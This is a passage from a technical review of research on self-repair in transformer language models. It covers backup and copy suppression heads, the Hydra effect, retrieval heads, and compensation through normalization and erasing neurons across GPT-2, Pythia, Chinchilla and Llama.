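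It is less clear which part of the name movers' output the backups respond to. When McDougall and colleagues removed the direction that raises the logit of "Mary" from the name movers' signal, most backups behaved much as before. Strengthening this direction made the negative heads attend more to her name but did not reliably turn the backups away from it. Even for L10H7, the rest of the name movers' output contributed slightly more to the head's preference for "Mary" than this direction did. The researchers don't know what the rest represents.

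In Pythia, Gupta and colleagues found a sharper difference between copy suppression heads and backup heads. They removed the name-copying heads' output only from the input of selected later heads. The copy suppression heads subtracted less, as they would after a full ablation. The backup heads barely responded or contributed slightly less, so in these models their response to a full ablation seems to depend on changes elsewhere in the network.

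### The search in other models

Researchers can look for copy suppression heads by scoring each head on how much it lowers the logit of a token that the model could copy. McDougall and colleagues did this on the name task and on repeated sequences of random tokens, where some heads oppose the prediction that the sequence will repeat. Across GPT-2, Pythia and other models, heads that lowered the correct token's logit on one task tended to do so on the other. Some of these heads were in a Pythia model with more than 6 billion parameters. Random tokens contain no indirect objects, so the heads are unlikely to be specialized for the name task.

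The other way is to test the weights. In GPT-2 medium, the two heads that stood out on the QK test were among the three that lowered the correct name most. Gupta and colleagues combined the QK and OV tests, using 2,048 sampled tokens. A token passed if it was among the head's five strongest matches. With a pass mark of half the tokens on both tests, one head passed in Pythia 410M and two in Pythia 12B.

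A head can pass either kind of test and still play a different role from L10H7. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found copy suppression heads in the name circuits of Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, but these mostly helped with the task by lowering the wrong name. Both names are already strong predictions before these heads act, and the heads lower the one that occurs more often. In part of the study, they counted a head only if ablating it reduced the logit difference. This rule excludes heads like L10H7, so it may make the helpful kind look more dominant than it is. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists their heads for Pythia 160M, including one of each kind.

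| Model | Head | How researchers identified it | Name it lowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | L9H5 | Circuit analysis | Right |
| Pythia 160M | L8H9 | Circuit analysis; replacing the output of each head | Wrong |
| Pythia 410M | L12H12 | Replacing the output of each head | Wrong |
| Pythia 1B | L11H0 | Replacing the output of each head | Wrong |
| Llama 2 7B | L26H28 | Effect on copied tokens in web text | No clear role in the name task |
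| Llama 2 13B | L30H24 | Effect on copied tokens in web text | No clear role in the name task |

The heads in the table that were identified by replacement come from Dahiya and Blondin. They selected the head whose replacement reduced the logit difference most, but did not test whether its weights suppress tokens in general.

Ablating the name movers can release suppression only from a head that was lowering the right name, "Mary". A head that lowers "John" was already helping, so it has no suppression of "Mary" to release. This may partly explain why the two highest-scoring heads in Pythia 1B and in Pythia 1.4B released almost no suppression when Gupta and colleagues ablated the heads that copy the right name.

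Release may also come from a head that does not fit the definition. In Stanford GPT-2 Small E, a separately trained version of GPT-2 small, McDougall and colleagues found a head that opposed the right name less after they ablated the name movers. But in the intact model, this head, unlike L10H7, attended equally to the right name and to the second mention of the wrong one.

The peer-reviewed version of *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes the Llama 2 heads, which suppress copied tokens on web text, but more weakly than the heads in smaller models. On the name task, the direct effects of all heads were smaller still, and there was no clear division between heads that raised the right name and heads that lowered it. McDougall and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 solves the task differently, perhaps without attending directly from the last word to the right name.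 If so, Llama 2 has no close equivalent of the name movers to ablate, and therefore no direct counterpart to the 39% result.

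## Self-repair measured in Chinchilla, Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama

Wang and colleagues left open whether the compensation they saw in GPT-2 small occurs outside the name task. To find out, especially in models that may lack name movers, researchers need a measurement that works for any head or layer. McGrath and colleagues developed one for whole layers, and Rushing and Nanda used a similar one for single heads.

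### Whole attention layers in Chinchilla 7B

McGrath and colleagues took 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset for testing methods that edit a model's factual knowledge. Each prompt names a subject and a relation and leaves the model to complete the fact. For example, "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" should continue with "baseball".

For each prompt, the researchers ran the intact model and recorded the direct effect of every attention layer and MLP layer on the logit of the model's top prediction. They then ablated one attention layer at the last position, replacing its output with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn, and recorded the direct effects again. The comparison shows which later layers changed, and whether they raised the logit more or lowered it less.

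In the examples they present, which include the ablation of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before. The other attention layers barely changed. Many of the later MLP layers had been lowering the answer's logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues named the growth of layer 20 the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. (They concede that the myth doesn't quite fit, partly because the model usually ends up worse off.)

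Their toy model explains why the changes in individual layers matter. An early component adds $x$ to an output and a later component adds $f$, so the output is $x + f$. Suppose $x$ is normally 2, and ablating the early component sets it to 0. If the later component always cancels the early one, then $f = -x$ and the output is 0 before and after the ablation. If the later component instead adds nothing when $x$ is 2 and adds 2 when $x$ is 0, the output is 2 both times. The ablation has no total effect in either case, but only the second is recruitment, because the later component replaces what was removed rather than just ceasing to cancel it.

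McGrath and colleagues call their first examples largely anecdotal, so they went on to ablate every layer on every prompt. When they ablated attention layer $k$, they measured compensation by adding up the changes in direct effect downstream:

$$\mathrm{CE}_k = \sum_{l>k} \Delta\mathrm{DE}(\mathrm{Attn}_l) + \sum_{l \ge k} \Delta\mathrm{DE}(\mathrm{MLP}_l)$$

The second sum includes layer $k$ itself because Chinchilla's MLP comes after attention within each layer. For each layer, they then fitted a straight line across prompts to see how well the layer's direct effect in the intact model predicted the compensation for ablating it.

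The fit was best at layer 23 of 32, where the line explained 92% of the variance in compensation. That figure measures how closely compensation tracked the lost direct effect, while the slope of the line shows how much of the loss the model restored. With a slope of 0.7, for example, if the layer contributed 2 logits more on one prompt than on another, compensation would be 1.4 logits higher on that prompt. The slope was below 1 at every layer past layer 13, so compensation at those layers was partial. McGrath and colleagues estimate that at the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the model regained about 70% of the lost logit.

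The relationship was weak for early and very late layers. Ablating an early layer did a lot of damage, but early layers have almost no direct effect to restore. Very late layers have few components after them that could compensate.

The source of the compensation also changed with the depth of the ablated layer. For early layers, most of it came from other attention layers. By layer 22, changes in the MLP layers better predicted the total compensation, and at layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLP layers that stopped lowering the answer's logit. The 92% figure is therefore better evidence of this release than of one attention layer replacing another, even though the paper attributes it to the Hydra effect.

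These results come from one model and one kind of prompt. Ablating a whole attention layer is also a drastic change, and the growth of layer 20 might involve one head or many. McGrath and colleagues left open whether the same heads respond on different prompts, and how often self-repair occurs on the rest of a model's training text.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on ordinary text from the Pile, the large collection on which EleutherAI trained the Pythia models. They resample-ablated one head at a time, replacing its output with its output on unrelated text from the Pile. They used one million tokens for Pythia, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and fewer for GPT-2 large and Llama 7B. The paper describes its data as the full pretraining distribution, but this is strictly true only of Pythia, because GPT-2 and Llama were trained on different collections.

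Rushing and Nanda first plotted each head's direct effect in Pythia 1B against the change in the correct token's logit after ablation, averaged over all tokens. Without repair or breakage, the heads would lie on a straight line, but ablating many of them lowered the logit by less than their direct effect. Some of these heads were in the last layer, where attention and the MLP run in parallel, so only the final normalization can compensate. They made the same plot for Pythia 410M, GPT-2 medium and Llama 7B.

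A typical head has a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so averaging over all tokens is uninformative for most heads. For their main comparison, Rushing and Nanda therefore assessed each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. They compared Pythia 160M, 410M and 1B, GPT-2 small, medium and large, and Llama 7B. Self-repair followed a broadly similar pattern across the models, appearing in many heads of the later layers, but heads within the same layer differed widely.

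Early heads, like the early layers in Chinchilla, have little direct effect, so the measurement would barely detect any backup they may have. This pattern therefore doesn't show that only late heads have backup.

Rushing and Nanda expect that choosing the top 2% of tokens also strengthens the part of the repair that comes from normalization, because when a head strongly supports the right token, other components probably support it too. Their main comparison therefore describes each head when it is most useful, and the amount of repair may differ on other tokens. Some repair also appears in the averages over all tokens, so this selection did not create the effect.

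### What "imperfect" and "noisy" mean

Rushing and Nanda describe self-repair as imperfect and noisy. It is imperfect because ablating a head usually still lowers the correct token's logit by a small but noticeable amount, so on average other components restore only part of what the head contributed.

Self-repair is noisy because it varies widely between tokens, which the average hides. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on each of two tokens. After the ablation, one token's logit falls by 0.6 and the other's rises by 0.2. The average fall is 0.2, so the average repair is 0.3. But the repair is -0.1 on the first token, where the logit fell by slightly more than the head's direct effect, and 0.7 on the second, where the model overcorrected and did better without the head.

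Rushing and Nanda picked four heads in Pythia 410M and plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each. Two of the heads, L22H11 and L20H6, show repair on average, but the amount varies greatly from token to token. On some tokens it is far smaller than the head's direct effect, and on others it exceeds that effect, so the logit rises after the ablation.

For the other two heads, L23H1 and L20H14, the direct effect on a token hardly predicts how ablating the head will change that token's logit. This would be expected of a head with little direct effect, but L20H14 has a substantial one. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the rest of the model may compensate almost completely for the loss of L20H14. The logit changes would then scatter around roughly zero, however much the head had contributed.

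They had expected single heads to behave more predictably than the whole layers in McGrath and colleagues' study, and were surprised that some did not. They also reject simple rules, such as the idea that the model repairs 70% of every late head's direct effect. The 70% in Chinchilla is an average for whole layers on factual prompts, so it can't be used to correct the result of ablating a particular head on a particular text.

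Some of the scatter probably has little to do with compensation. The token plots show a head's original direct effect rather than the change in it, so any support that the replacement output happens to give the right token adds to the scatter. L23H1 is in the last layer of Pythia 410M, where no other head or MLP layer can respond to its ablation, so its scatter must come from the replacement outputs and the final normalization.

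The study also gives no overall repair percentage for each model because the measurements are too noisy. The percentage is the repair divided by the direct effect, which is close to zero on many tokens. If a head contributes 0.01 logits and the rest of the model changes by 0.2, the formula gives a repair of 2,000%, and a few such tokens would dominate any average. The results therefore show that self-repair exists in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, but they can't be used to rank the three families.

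### Retrieval heads in newer models

*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that other heads in Llama 3 can respond to an ablation without preserving the correct answer. The paper studies heads that copy information from a long text. Lin, Li and colleagues hid a sentence containing a random identifier in an unrelated document and asked the model to repeat the identifier. A head counted as a retrieval head at a given step if it attended most to a token in the hidden sentence and the model then produced that token.

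Lin and colleagues found that the active retrieval heads change from one token to the next. Earlier studies had looked for a fixed set of heads that retrieve most often. The table compares the heads active at each step with the 20 that retrieve most often overall. The overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| Model | Average retrieval heads per step | Heads that retrieved at least once | Overlap with the usual 20 |
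|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 0.31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.46 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.18 |

The overlaps look lower than they are, because if only 6 heads are active and all of them belong to the usual 20, the overlap is still just 0.3. But a few hundred different heads took part at some point in each model, far more than the usual 20.

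Lin and colleagues then tested whether the usual heads could stand in for the active ones. At each step, they ran Llama 3.1 8B intact, noted which heads were retrieving, disabled $k$ of them and ran the step again. They counted the heads that met the definition only after the ablation. When $k$ was 5 or more, 4.5 to 7 of the usual 20 heads began to retrieve. Accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time $k$ reached 20.

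The count of 4.5 to 7 is higher than at a typical step, because Lin and colleagues took the highest count from any single step of each answer and averaged these over 20 runs. They used the highest count because, under heavy ablation, retrieval often collapsed in the later steps and no heads qualified. Their definition may also lower the count in later steps. A head qualifies only if it attends to the token the model produces, so when the model produces a wrong token, a head that still attends to the right one isn't counted.

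We also can't tell from these results how much of the lost logit the new heads restored, because Lin and colleagues measured where heads attend and whether the final answer was right. The model scores zero if it gets even one character of the identifier wrong. If an identifier took 20 tokens and an ablated model still got each one right 90% of the time, it would complete only about 12% of the identifiers. The model could therefore repair much of the damage at each step and still have very low accuracy.

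This helps reconcile the result with the one from GPT-2 small, where ablating the three name movers hardly changed the logit difference. Lin and colleagues removed more heads, chose them again for each token and required a long answer without errors. At $k = 20$ they disabled more heads than were retrieving at an average step, so they must often have left no retrieval head active. They report that disabling the active heads also did far more harm than disabling the usual ones on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts from a text.

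### The apparent exceptions

Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally, without giving figures, that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. Induction heads look up what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. They suggest that the model relies on dedicated heads for such basic operations because it may need them on every text.

For previous-token heads, their method was almost bound to produce this result, because these heads act mainly through later heads. The evidence from GPT-2 small's name circuit has the same problem. When Gong and colleagues ablated the induction heads there, the logit difference fell sharply, but those heads affect the answer through the S-inhibition heads, not directly.

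Induction heads that directly raise the logit of the next token would make a better test, and two studies have ablated heads that copy in this way. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested several models on sequences in which a block of random tokens appears twice. A model with working induction heads predicts the second copy much better than the first. Mean-ablating the five strongest induction heads in each model removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of this improvement.

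A model can still do a task after an ablation without any self-repair, so this need not contradict the anecdote, even though the models evidently have other ways to do the task. For example, three heads might each add 2 logits to the right token, which then leads its nearest competitor by 5. If someone ablates one head and the other two heads' outputs stay the same, the logit falls by 2 and the right token still comes first. The model's accuracy doesn't change, but the formula gives a self-repair of zero because no other component changed its output.

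*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a case that closely resembles self-repair. A model trained on an in-context learning task reached about 98% accuracy with only its strongest induction head, and also about 98% with that head removed and the weaker ones left in. The paper concludes that the heads' contributions add up, which would explain the result without any head changing its behaviour.

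*The Communication Map of a Transformer* contains another hint that the induction heads it studied do not back each other up. The study ablated larger groups of heads in which the induction heads were concentrated. In Pythia 2.8B, this group had 443 of 1,024 heads, and ablating it removed 97.1% of the improvement. In the four models where the top five heads mattered on their own, ablating those five and the rest of the group separately did more damage in total than ablating the whole group at once. Gong and colleagues found the opposite with name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small.

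An induction group would show this pattern of damage if its members depended on each other, because removing either part would disable much of the same process. A simpler possible explanation is that a model can't lose much more than all of its improvement, which limits the damage from the joint ablation. Neither study compared each head's direct effect with the change in the logit, so it remains untested whether induction heads are an exception.

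### Three meanings of "universal"

McGrath and colleagues suggested that self-repair might be an instance of universality, the idea that different networks learn similar features and circuits. The evidence at the time came from one task in GPT-2 small and another in Chinchilla. There is more evidence now, but "universal" could mean that every model family shows some self-repair, that it happens through the same mechanisms, or that the heads involved have the same roles. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

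The claim that every family shows some repair has the most support. Rushing and Nanda used the same formula on GPT-2, Pythia and Llama and found repair in all three, and McGrath and colleagues found it in Chinchilla with a related measure. Gong and colleagues' search for backup heads also did better than a random choice of heads in eight models outside the GPT-2 family.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, add evidence from a different kind of test on Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models. They asked each model whether a statement was true or false. They then found one or two MLP neurons that strongly influenced the answer and replaced their activations with those from a matching statement with the opposite truth value. This cut the model's preference for the right answer by slightly more than half. Of 81 later units they examined, 52 reliably shifted in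 favour of the right answer as the signal from these neurons weakened, and 16 reliably shifted against it. They chose units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so these proportions may not hold for the whole model.

Even so, the claim is modest. It would be true of a family in which other components compensated only partly, and only for a few heads. It also doesn't specify how much repair to expect, which Gupta and colleagues found to vary greatly with model size even within Pythia. Neither McGrath and colleagues nor Rushing and Nanda tested OPT, so their results don't show whether the claim holds for that family.

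The evidence is mixed on whether different model families repair themselves through the same mechanisms. Rushing and Nanda found that, in several families, repair comes partly from normalization and partly from MLP neurons that stop cancelling an earlier head's output. But each mechanism's share of the repair changes with depth even within Chinchilla, and parallel layers rule out some mechanisms that sequential layers allow. Two families could therefore show similar amounts of repair for different reasons.

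Patrawala and colleagues found one route to self-repair that may not be general, in which neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's outputs. They measured this cancellation by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In the five families that show the effect, the outputs of neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's cancellation changed roughly in proportion. We would therefore expect ablating a layer in Llama 3 to make the following layer cancel less.

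GPT-2 compensates for ablated heads without such general cancellation, so self-repair doesn't require it. The cancellation may explain little of the repair that Rushing and Nanda measured in Llama, because it is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and they found repair mainly in later ones. Two layers can also write opposing vectors without either affecting the logit of the right answer.

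These measurements don't show whether the same head roles recur across models. McGrath and colleagues studied whole layers, and Rushing and Nanda measured how much the model compensated for each head without classifying the heads that responded. Finding repair in Llama 7B therefore doesn't show that Llama has name movers, backup name movers or a counterpart of GPT-2's L10H7. Lin and colleagues used the same definition of a retrieval head in Llama, Qwen and Phi models and found heads that fit it in all of them. But the heads that fit it changed from token to token, so a list of retrieval heads drawn from one set of texts may miss many of the heads that retrieve information in another.

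## Compensation through normalization and erasing neurons

When Rushing and Nanda ablated last-layer heads in Pythia 1B, only the final normalization could compensate. They had expected heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all self-repair. For heads in earlier layers, they traced another part of the self-repair to individual MLP neurons that had been cancelling some of the ablated head's output. Like normalization, these neurons can compensate without a backup head.

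### How a smaller divisor raises the logit

The effect of normalization is easiest to derive for one of these last-layer heads. Let $r$ be the final residual stream in the intact run, $S$ the divisor and $u$ the direction that raises the right token's logit before the division. Ablating the head changes its output by $\Delta h$ and the divisor from $S$ to $S'$. Leaving out a constant that some normalization layers add, the two logits are

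$$\text{logit} = \frac{u \cdot r}{S}, \qquad \text{logit}' = \frac{u \cdot (r + \Delta h)}{S'}$$

Direct effects use the old divisor, so the change in the head's direct effect is $\Delta\mathrm{DE} = u \cdot \Delta h / S$. Substituting this into the second logit gives

$$\text{logit}' = \frac{S}{S'}\,(\text{logit} + \Delta\mathrm{DE})$$

and subtracting the original logit gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda use:

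$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

If the divisor shrinks, $S/S'$ is above 1, which increases both the existing logit and the loss of the head's contribution. The increase in the existing logit is usually larger, because one head's direct effect is normally much smaller than the whole logit.

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 to the original logit, and removing the head's contribution subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss.

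Subtracting $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ from both sides gives the self-repair itself:

$$\text{self-repair} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)(\text{logit} + \Delta\mathrm{DE})$$

For a given ratio, the amount of self-repair depends mostly on the size of the logit and hardly at all on the head's contribution. If the head in the example had contributed only 0.1, the same ratio would have added 0.30 to the logit, three times the loss, for a net rise of 0.2. This is probably one reason self-repair varies so much from token to token and sometimes overcorrects.

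A smaller divisor enlarges all logits by the same factor, which widens the gap between any two tokens, whether the right or the wrong one is ahead. Rushing and Nanda calculate that a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 to a gap of 10 logits. This is not negligible, because a head's direct effect often counts as significant from about 1 logit upwards.

Normalization therefore repairs less when researchers measure a logit difference instead of a single logit. A ratio of 1.02 would add only 0.07 to GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56 on the name task, but 0.30 to a single logit of 15.

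### Why ablation usually shrinks the divisor

Apart from LayerNorm's initial subtraction, the divisor in both LayerNorm and RMSNorm is proportional to the length of the residual stream, so this kind of self-repair can also occur in Llama. Removing a head's output $h$ changes the squared length as follows:

$$\|r - h\|^2 = \|r\|^2 - 2\,r \cdot h + \|h\|^2$$

Removing $h$ shortens the stream if $h$ points broadly the same way as $r$. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this alignment is common because the outputs of different components are often correlated, especially on tokens where the head strongly supports the right answer. A replacement output from unrelated text is unlikely to point the same way as the stream, so it doesn't restore the lost length.

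They tested this on L11H2 in Pythia 160M, a last-layer head they chose because it shows the effect well. They ablated it on one million tokens and kept the 2% where its direct effect was largest. The ratio $S/S'$ was above 1 on 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation, and 100% with zero ablation.

Zero-ablating another last-layer head in the same model sometimes raised the right token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token. (This head is L11H10 in the paper's text but L11H0 in the plot's caption.) A separate plot for L11H0 shows that zero ablation can shorten the stream by around 5%. By the formula above, removing a direct effect of 0.5 and shortening the stream by 5% would raise a logit of 15 by about 0.26. A researcher who saw only the logit might conclude that the head had been harmful.

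Zero ablation is more disruptive for some heads than for others. Rushing and Nanda found that zero-ablating L11H3 in GPT-2 small changed the divisor by a large amount, but for another head in the same layer, all three kinds of ablation had similar effects.

When a head in an earlier layer is ablated, later components also respond, so researchers have to separate those components' effects from the effect of the change in the divisor. Rushing and Nanda did this by ablating a head and freezing all later heads and MLP layers. The logit recovered noticeably more when they let the divisor change than when they froze it too. For normal ablations, they subtracted the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers from the total self-repair and attributed the remainder to normalization.

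### How large is the effect?

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) provide an independent check on GPT-2 small in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They subtracted each head's output from the final residual stream, where no other component can respond, and recalculated the LayerNorm divisor. They then compared the resulting change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct effect under the original divisor. On 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average gap between the two was 49% of the average change, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

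Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 small to work with a constant in place of each divisor, and the gap in that model was zero. In a control model fine-tuned for the same number of steps with its normalization intact, the gap was 58%, so fine-tuning alone does not remove it. By the formula above, the gap equals the amount that normalization repairs under zero ablation, but they ignored its sign, so their 49% also includes cases where the divisor increased the loss.

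The table lists this figure with four others. The percentages have different denominators, so they are not estimates of the same quantity. The 14% and 19% were calculated from the published figures.

| Study | Models | Intervention | Effect of normalization | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Several families | Resample ablation of one head | Around 30% | The head's direct effect |
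| Baroni and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Subtraction of one head's output from the final stream | 49%, ignoring sign | The average change in the logit |
| Gupta and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | Zero ablation of ten name-copying heads | About 14% | All repair of the logit difference |
| Gong and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Zero ablation of the name movers | About 19% | The backups' growth in importance |
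| Ahmad and colleagues | Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 | Replacement of one or two neurons' activations | At most 4.5% | The change in three later neurons' contributions |

The 30% depends heavily on how Rushing and Nanda processed their data. For each token, they divided the repair from normalization by the head's direct effect. To limit extreme percentages, they used only the 2% of tokens where the direct effect was largest. They also counted anything below 0% as 0% and anything above 100% as 100%. For example, three tokens with values of −50%, 20% and 300% average 90% without this capping and 40% with it.

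The same 30% average could also come from very different patterns. Rushing and Nanda point out that normalization could, for instance, be repairing more than the whole direct effect in about 30% of cases. They call the figure directional rather than precise.

Their paper also describes the figure in two ways, as a share of the head's direct effect and as a share of self-repair, which can differ a lot. If a head has a direct effect of 1 and the model repairs 0.6, with 0.3 coming from normalization and 0.3 from other mechanisms, then normalization has repaired 30% of the direct effect but supplied half of the self-repair. The calculation they describe gives the share of the direct effect.

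Gupta and colleagues come closest to measuring normalization's share of self-repair. When they ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the total repair was 0.97 logits. Copy suppression heads and the remaining components supplied 0.83 logits, leaving about 0.14 for normalization. Normalization never contributed more than 0.21 logits in any of the ablations, and it slightly increased the damage when more than about 140 heads were ablated. These figures may be low partly because the study tracked a logit difference, and they come from one model and one task.

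Gong and colleagues tested whether normalization could explain their results on backup heads. Their method scores a head by how much more its ablation changes the output once the name movers have been removed. Known backups scored higher than other heads in 94.1% of pairwise comparisons. This rose to 98.3% when every normalization divisor was frozen at its value from the intact run. The backups kept 81% of their growth in importance, while the average for other heads went from about zero to slightly negative.

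Normalization had therefore been raising the scores of heads in general, which made the backups harder to distinguish. This is good evidence that the backups' response isn't just an effect of the divisor. The score uses squared changes in the whole output distribution, so this doesn't mean that normalization supplied 19% of the repair in logits.

Ahmad and colleagues found a much smaller effect, largely because they swapped in neuron activations from the opposite statement instead of deleting anything. In some runs they pushed the activations well beyond those values. A swap replaces the old signal with a new one, so the residual stream need not shrink. In Qwen2.5, on true statements, it grew, giving an $S/S'$ of 0.89, which weakens every logit.

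They then calculated how much the change in the divisor could have altered the contributions of three later neurons, one in each model, using 50 pairs of statements per model. In half of the 12 cases they list, the divisor would have moved the contribution in the wrong direction. In the other half it explained at most 4.5% of the change. (This check left out Mistral.)

Changing the divisor also can't make a negative contribution positive, because it only multiplies the contribution by a positive number. But the Qwen neuron's contribution on true statements went from −2.86 in the intact model to +4.08 under the strongest intervention. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that normalization does not explain their result. They accept that it causes real self-repair when researchers delete a component, and caution that their check does not apply to those cases, so their 4.5% is compatible with the other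 figures in the table.

For ordinary ablations, normalization clearly contributes to self-repair, but its share is uncertain and probably varies with the measure. The GPT-2 models without normalization would allow a cleaner test, because any self-repair in them must come from heads and MLP layers. But these models differ somewhat from the originals. On web text, the small version had a loss of 3.08, compared with 3.01 for the control model.

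### Neurons that stop cancelling a head

McGrath and colleagues had already found that whole MLP layers in Chinchilla lower the answer's logit less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible. In their example, an early component P adds $x$ to a token's logit, and a later component N removes $0.7x$ in response, for a net gain of $0.3x$. If P is zero-ablated, N may have nothing left to cancel, and the logit falls by only $0.3x$. P's direct effect was $x$, so the self-repair is $0.7x$, even though N has not taken over any of P's function.

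Rushing and Nanda call it erasure when a neuron N cancels part of a head P's effect, and anti-erasure when N's opposing effect shrinks after P is ablated. Copy suppression heads cause self-repair in much the same way. Anti-erasure requires N to depend on P. If an earlier component drove both, P and N would still have opposite effects in the intact model, but ablating P would leave N's output unchanged. So a neuron with a negative direct effect may not be erasing the head under study, and researchers need to ablate the head to find out.

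A neuron computes an activation from the residual stream and adds back a fixed vector multiplied by that activation. It erases a head's output if that output raises the neuron's activation and the neuron's vector lowers the logit that the head raised. Removing the head then reduces the activation, so the neuron lowers that logit less.

The most detailed example is L10H11 in Pythia 160M, a head in the second-to-last layer. Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated it and kept the 2% of tokens on which the last MLP layer repaired the most. For each of these tokens, they picked the neuron whose direct effect increased most. On most of them, this neuron lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward. The selection rule alone does not explain this pattern, because it could also have picked neurons that went from having no effect to raising the logit.

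The last MLP layer as a whole usually raised the right token's logit on the same tokens, often strongly. Neuron-level measurements show that at least part of the layer's increase after ablation came from release, meaning that erasing neurons suppressed the token less. Someone who measured only the whole layer would miss this and might call the increase recruitment.

### A few large changes and many small ones

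Rushing and Nanda then ablated one head with a large average direct effect in each of four models and measured every neuron in the last MLP layer. They again used the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. In Llama 7B, the neuron that contributed most to self-repair made up for 10% of head L30H8's direct effect in more than 40% of cases.

The 10% is a lot for one neuron in a layer of 11,008. If the layer repaired half of the direct effect and all its neurons contributed equally, each would supply less than 0.005%. However, the largest of 11,008 changes would probably be positive even in a layer that repaired nothing overall. Comparing this neuron with the one whose change harmed the correct token most would show how unusual the 10% is.

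In GPT-2 small and the two Pythia models, the neurons that repaired most had typically been lowering the correct token's logit before the ablation. In Llama 7B, this was true only of the top-ranked neuron. The others near the top were not erasing anything on at least half of the tokens, so Llama's last MLP layer may combine release with recruitment. The Llama result comes from a single head, so it can't establish a difference between families.

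Differences in neuron design could also matter here. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a neuron's activation hardly ever goes far below zero, so a neuron that lowers a token's logit can stop lowering it but can't raise it much. Llama's neurons multiply two numbers, one of which can have either sign, so the same neuron can lower a token's logit before an ablation and raise it afterwards. In Ahmad and colleagues' study, the Qwen neuron, which has the same design, did this.

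The neurons with the largest changes account for only part of the response. In all four models, roughly 60% of the last layer's neurons barely changed, while the other 40% changed mostly by small amounts that added up. Rushing and Nanda ranked the neurons from the most helpful change to the most harmful and summed the absolute sizes of the changes. In Llama 7B, the neurons ranked from 2,000 to 9,000 accounted for less than 15% of the total. The rest came from the two ends of the ranking, where the changes most helped or most harmed the right token.

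Because these changes partly cancel, the share of self-repair that a few neurons supply can be misleading. Suppose three neurons together add 0.30 to the logit, a thousand others together add 0.25, and another thousand together subtract 0.25. The layer repairs 0.30 in total, so the three neurons seem to explain all of it even though two thousand others also responded. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that the sum for a few top neurons often came close to the whole layer's self-repair. They chose not to give a summary figure because small changes to the experiment could alter it.

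The neurons involved also differ between prompts. For L10H11, Rushing and Nanda took the 2% of tokens with the most self-repair and listed the ten last-layer neurons that repaired most on each. No neuron appeared in the top ten on more than 16% of these tokens. A neuron picked at random from the layer's 3,072 would appear on about 0.3%, so some neurons recur, but none is a general backup for the head.

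The same neurons often seemed to respond repeatedly within a single prompt. Rushing and Nanda suggest that different neurons erase different kinds of prediction, perhaps because each lowers the probability of a particular group of related tokens. A list of erasing neurons from one set of prompts may therefore miss most of the neurons that matter on another set, even for the same ablated head.

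## How repair changes with model size

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several sizes, but their measurements were too noisy to show whether it grows or shrinks as models get larger. Gupta and colleagues studied this question in six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, using the name task because the heads to ablate are easier to identify there. After similar damage, the three smaller models recovered all of the lost score, while the three larger ones recovered less than half.

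### Where the lost contribution goes

Gupta and colleagues first looked for retrieval heads. A head scores half a point on a sentence if its strongest attention from the last word goes to the right name and the model predicts that name. It scores another half point if its strongest attention from the second "John" goes to the first. Heads that averaged at least 0.1 counted as retrieval heads. The researchers removed copy suppression heads, ranked the rest by their direct contribution to the logit difference, and zero-ablated them from the top down. Because of this ranking, the heads they ablated first have much the same function as the name movers in GPT-2 small.

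They then split the effect of each ablation into terms:

| Term | Name | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $H$ | Output harm | How far the logit difference falls |
| $D$ | Deficit | The direct contribution that the ablated heads lose |
| $R$ | Release | How much less the copy suppression heads subtract |
| $B$ | Backup response | The net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP layers |
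| $N$ | Normalization | The change that remains because the final divisor is different |

The terms fit together as

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

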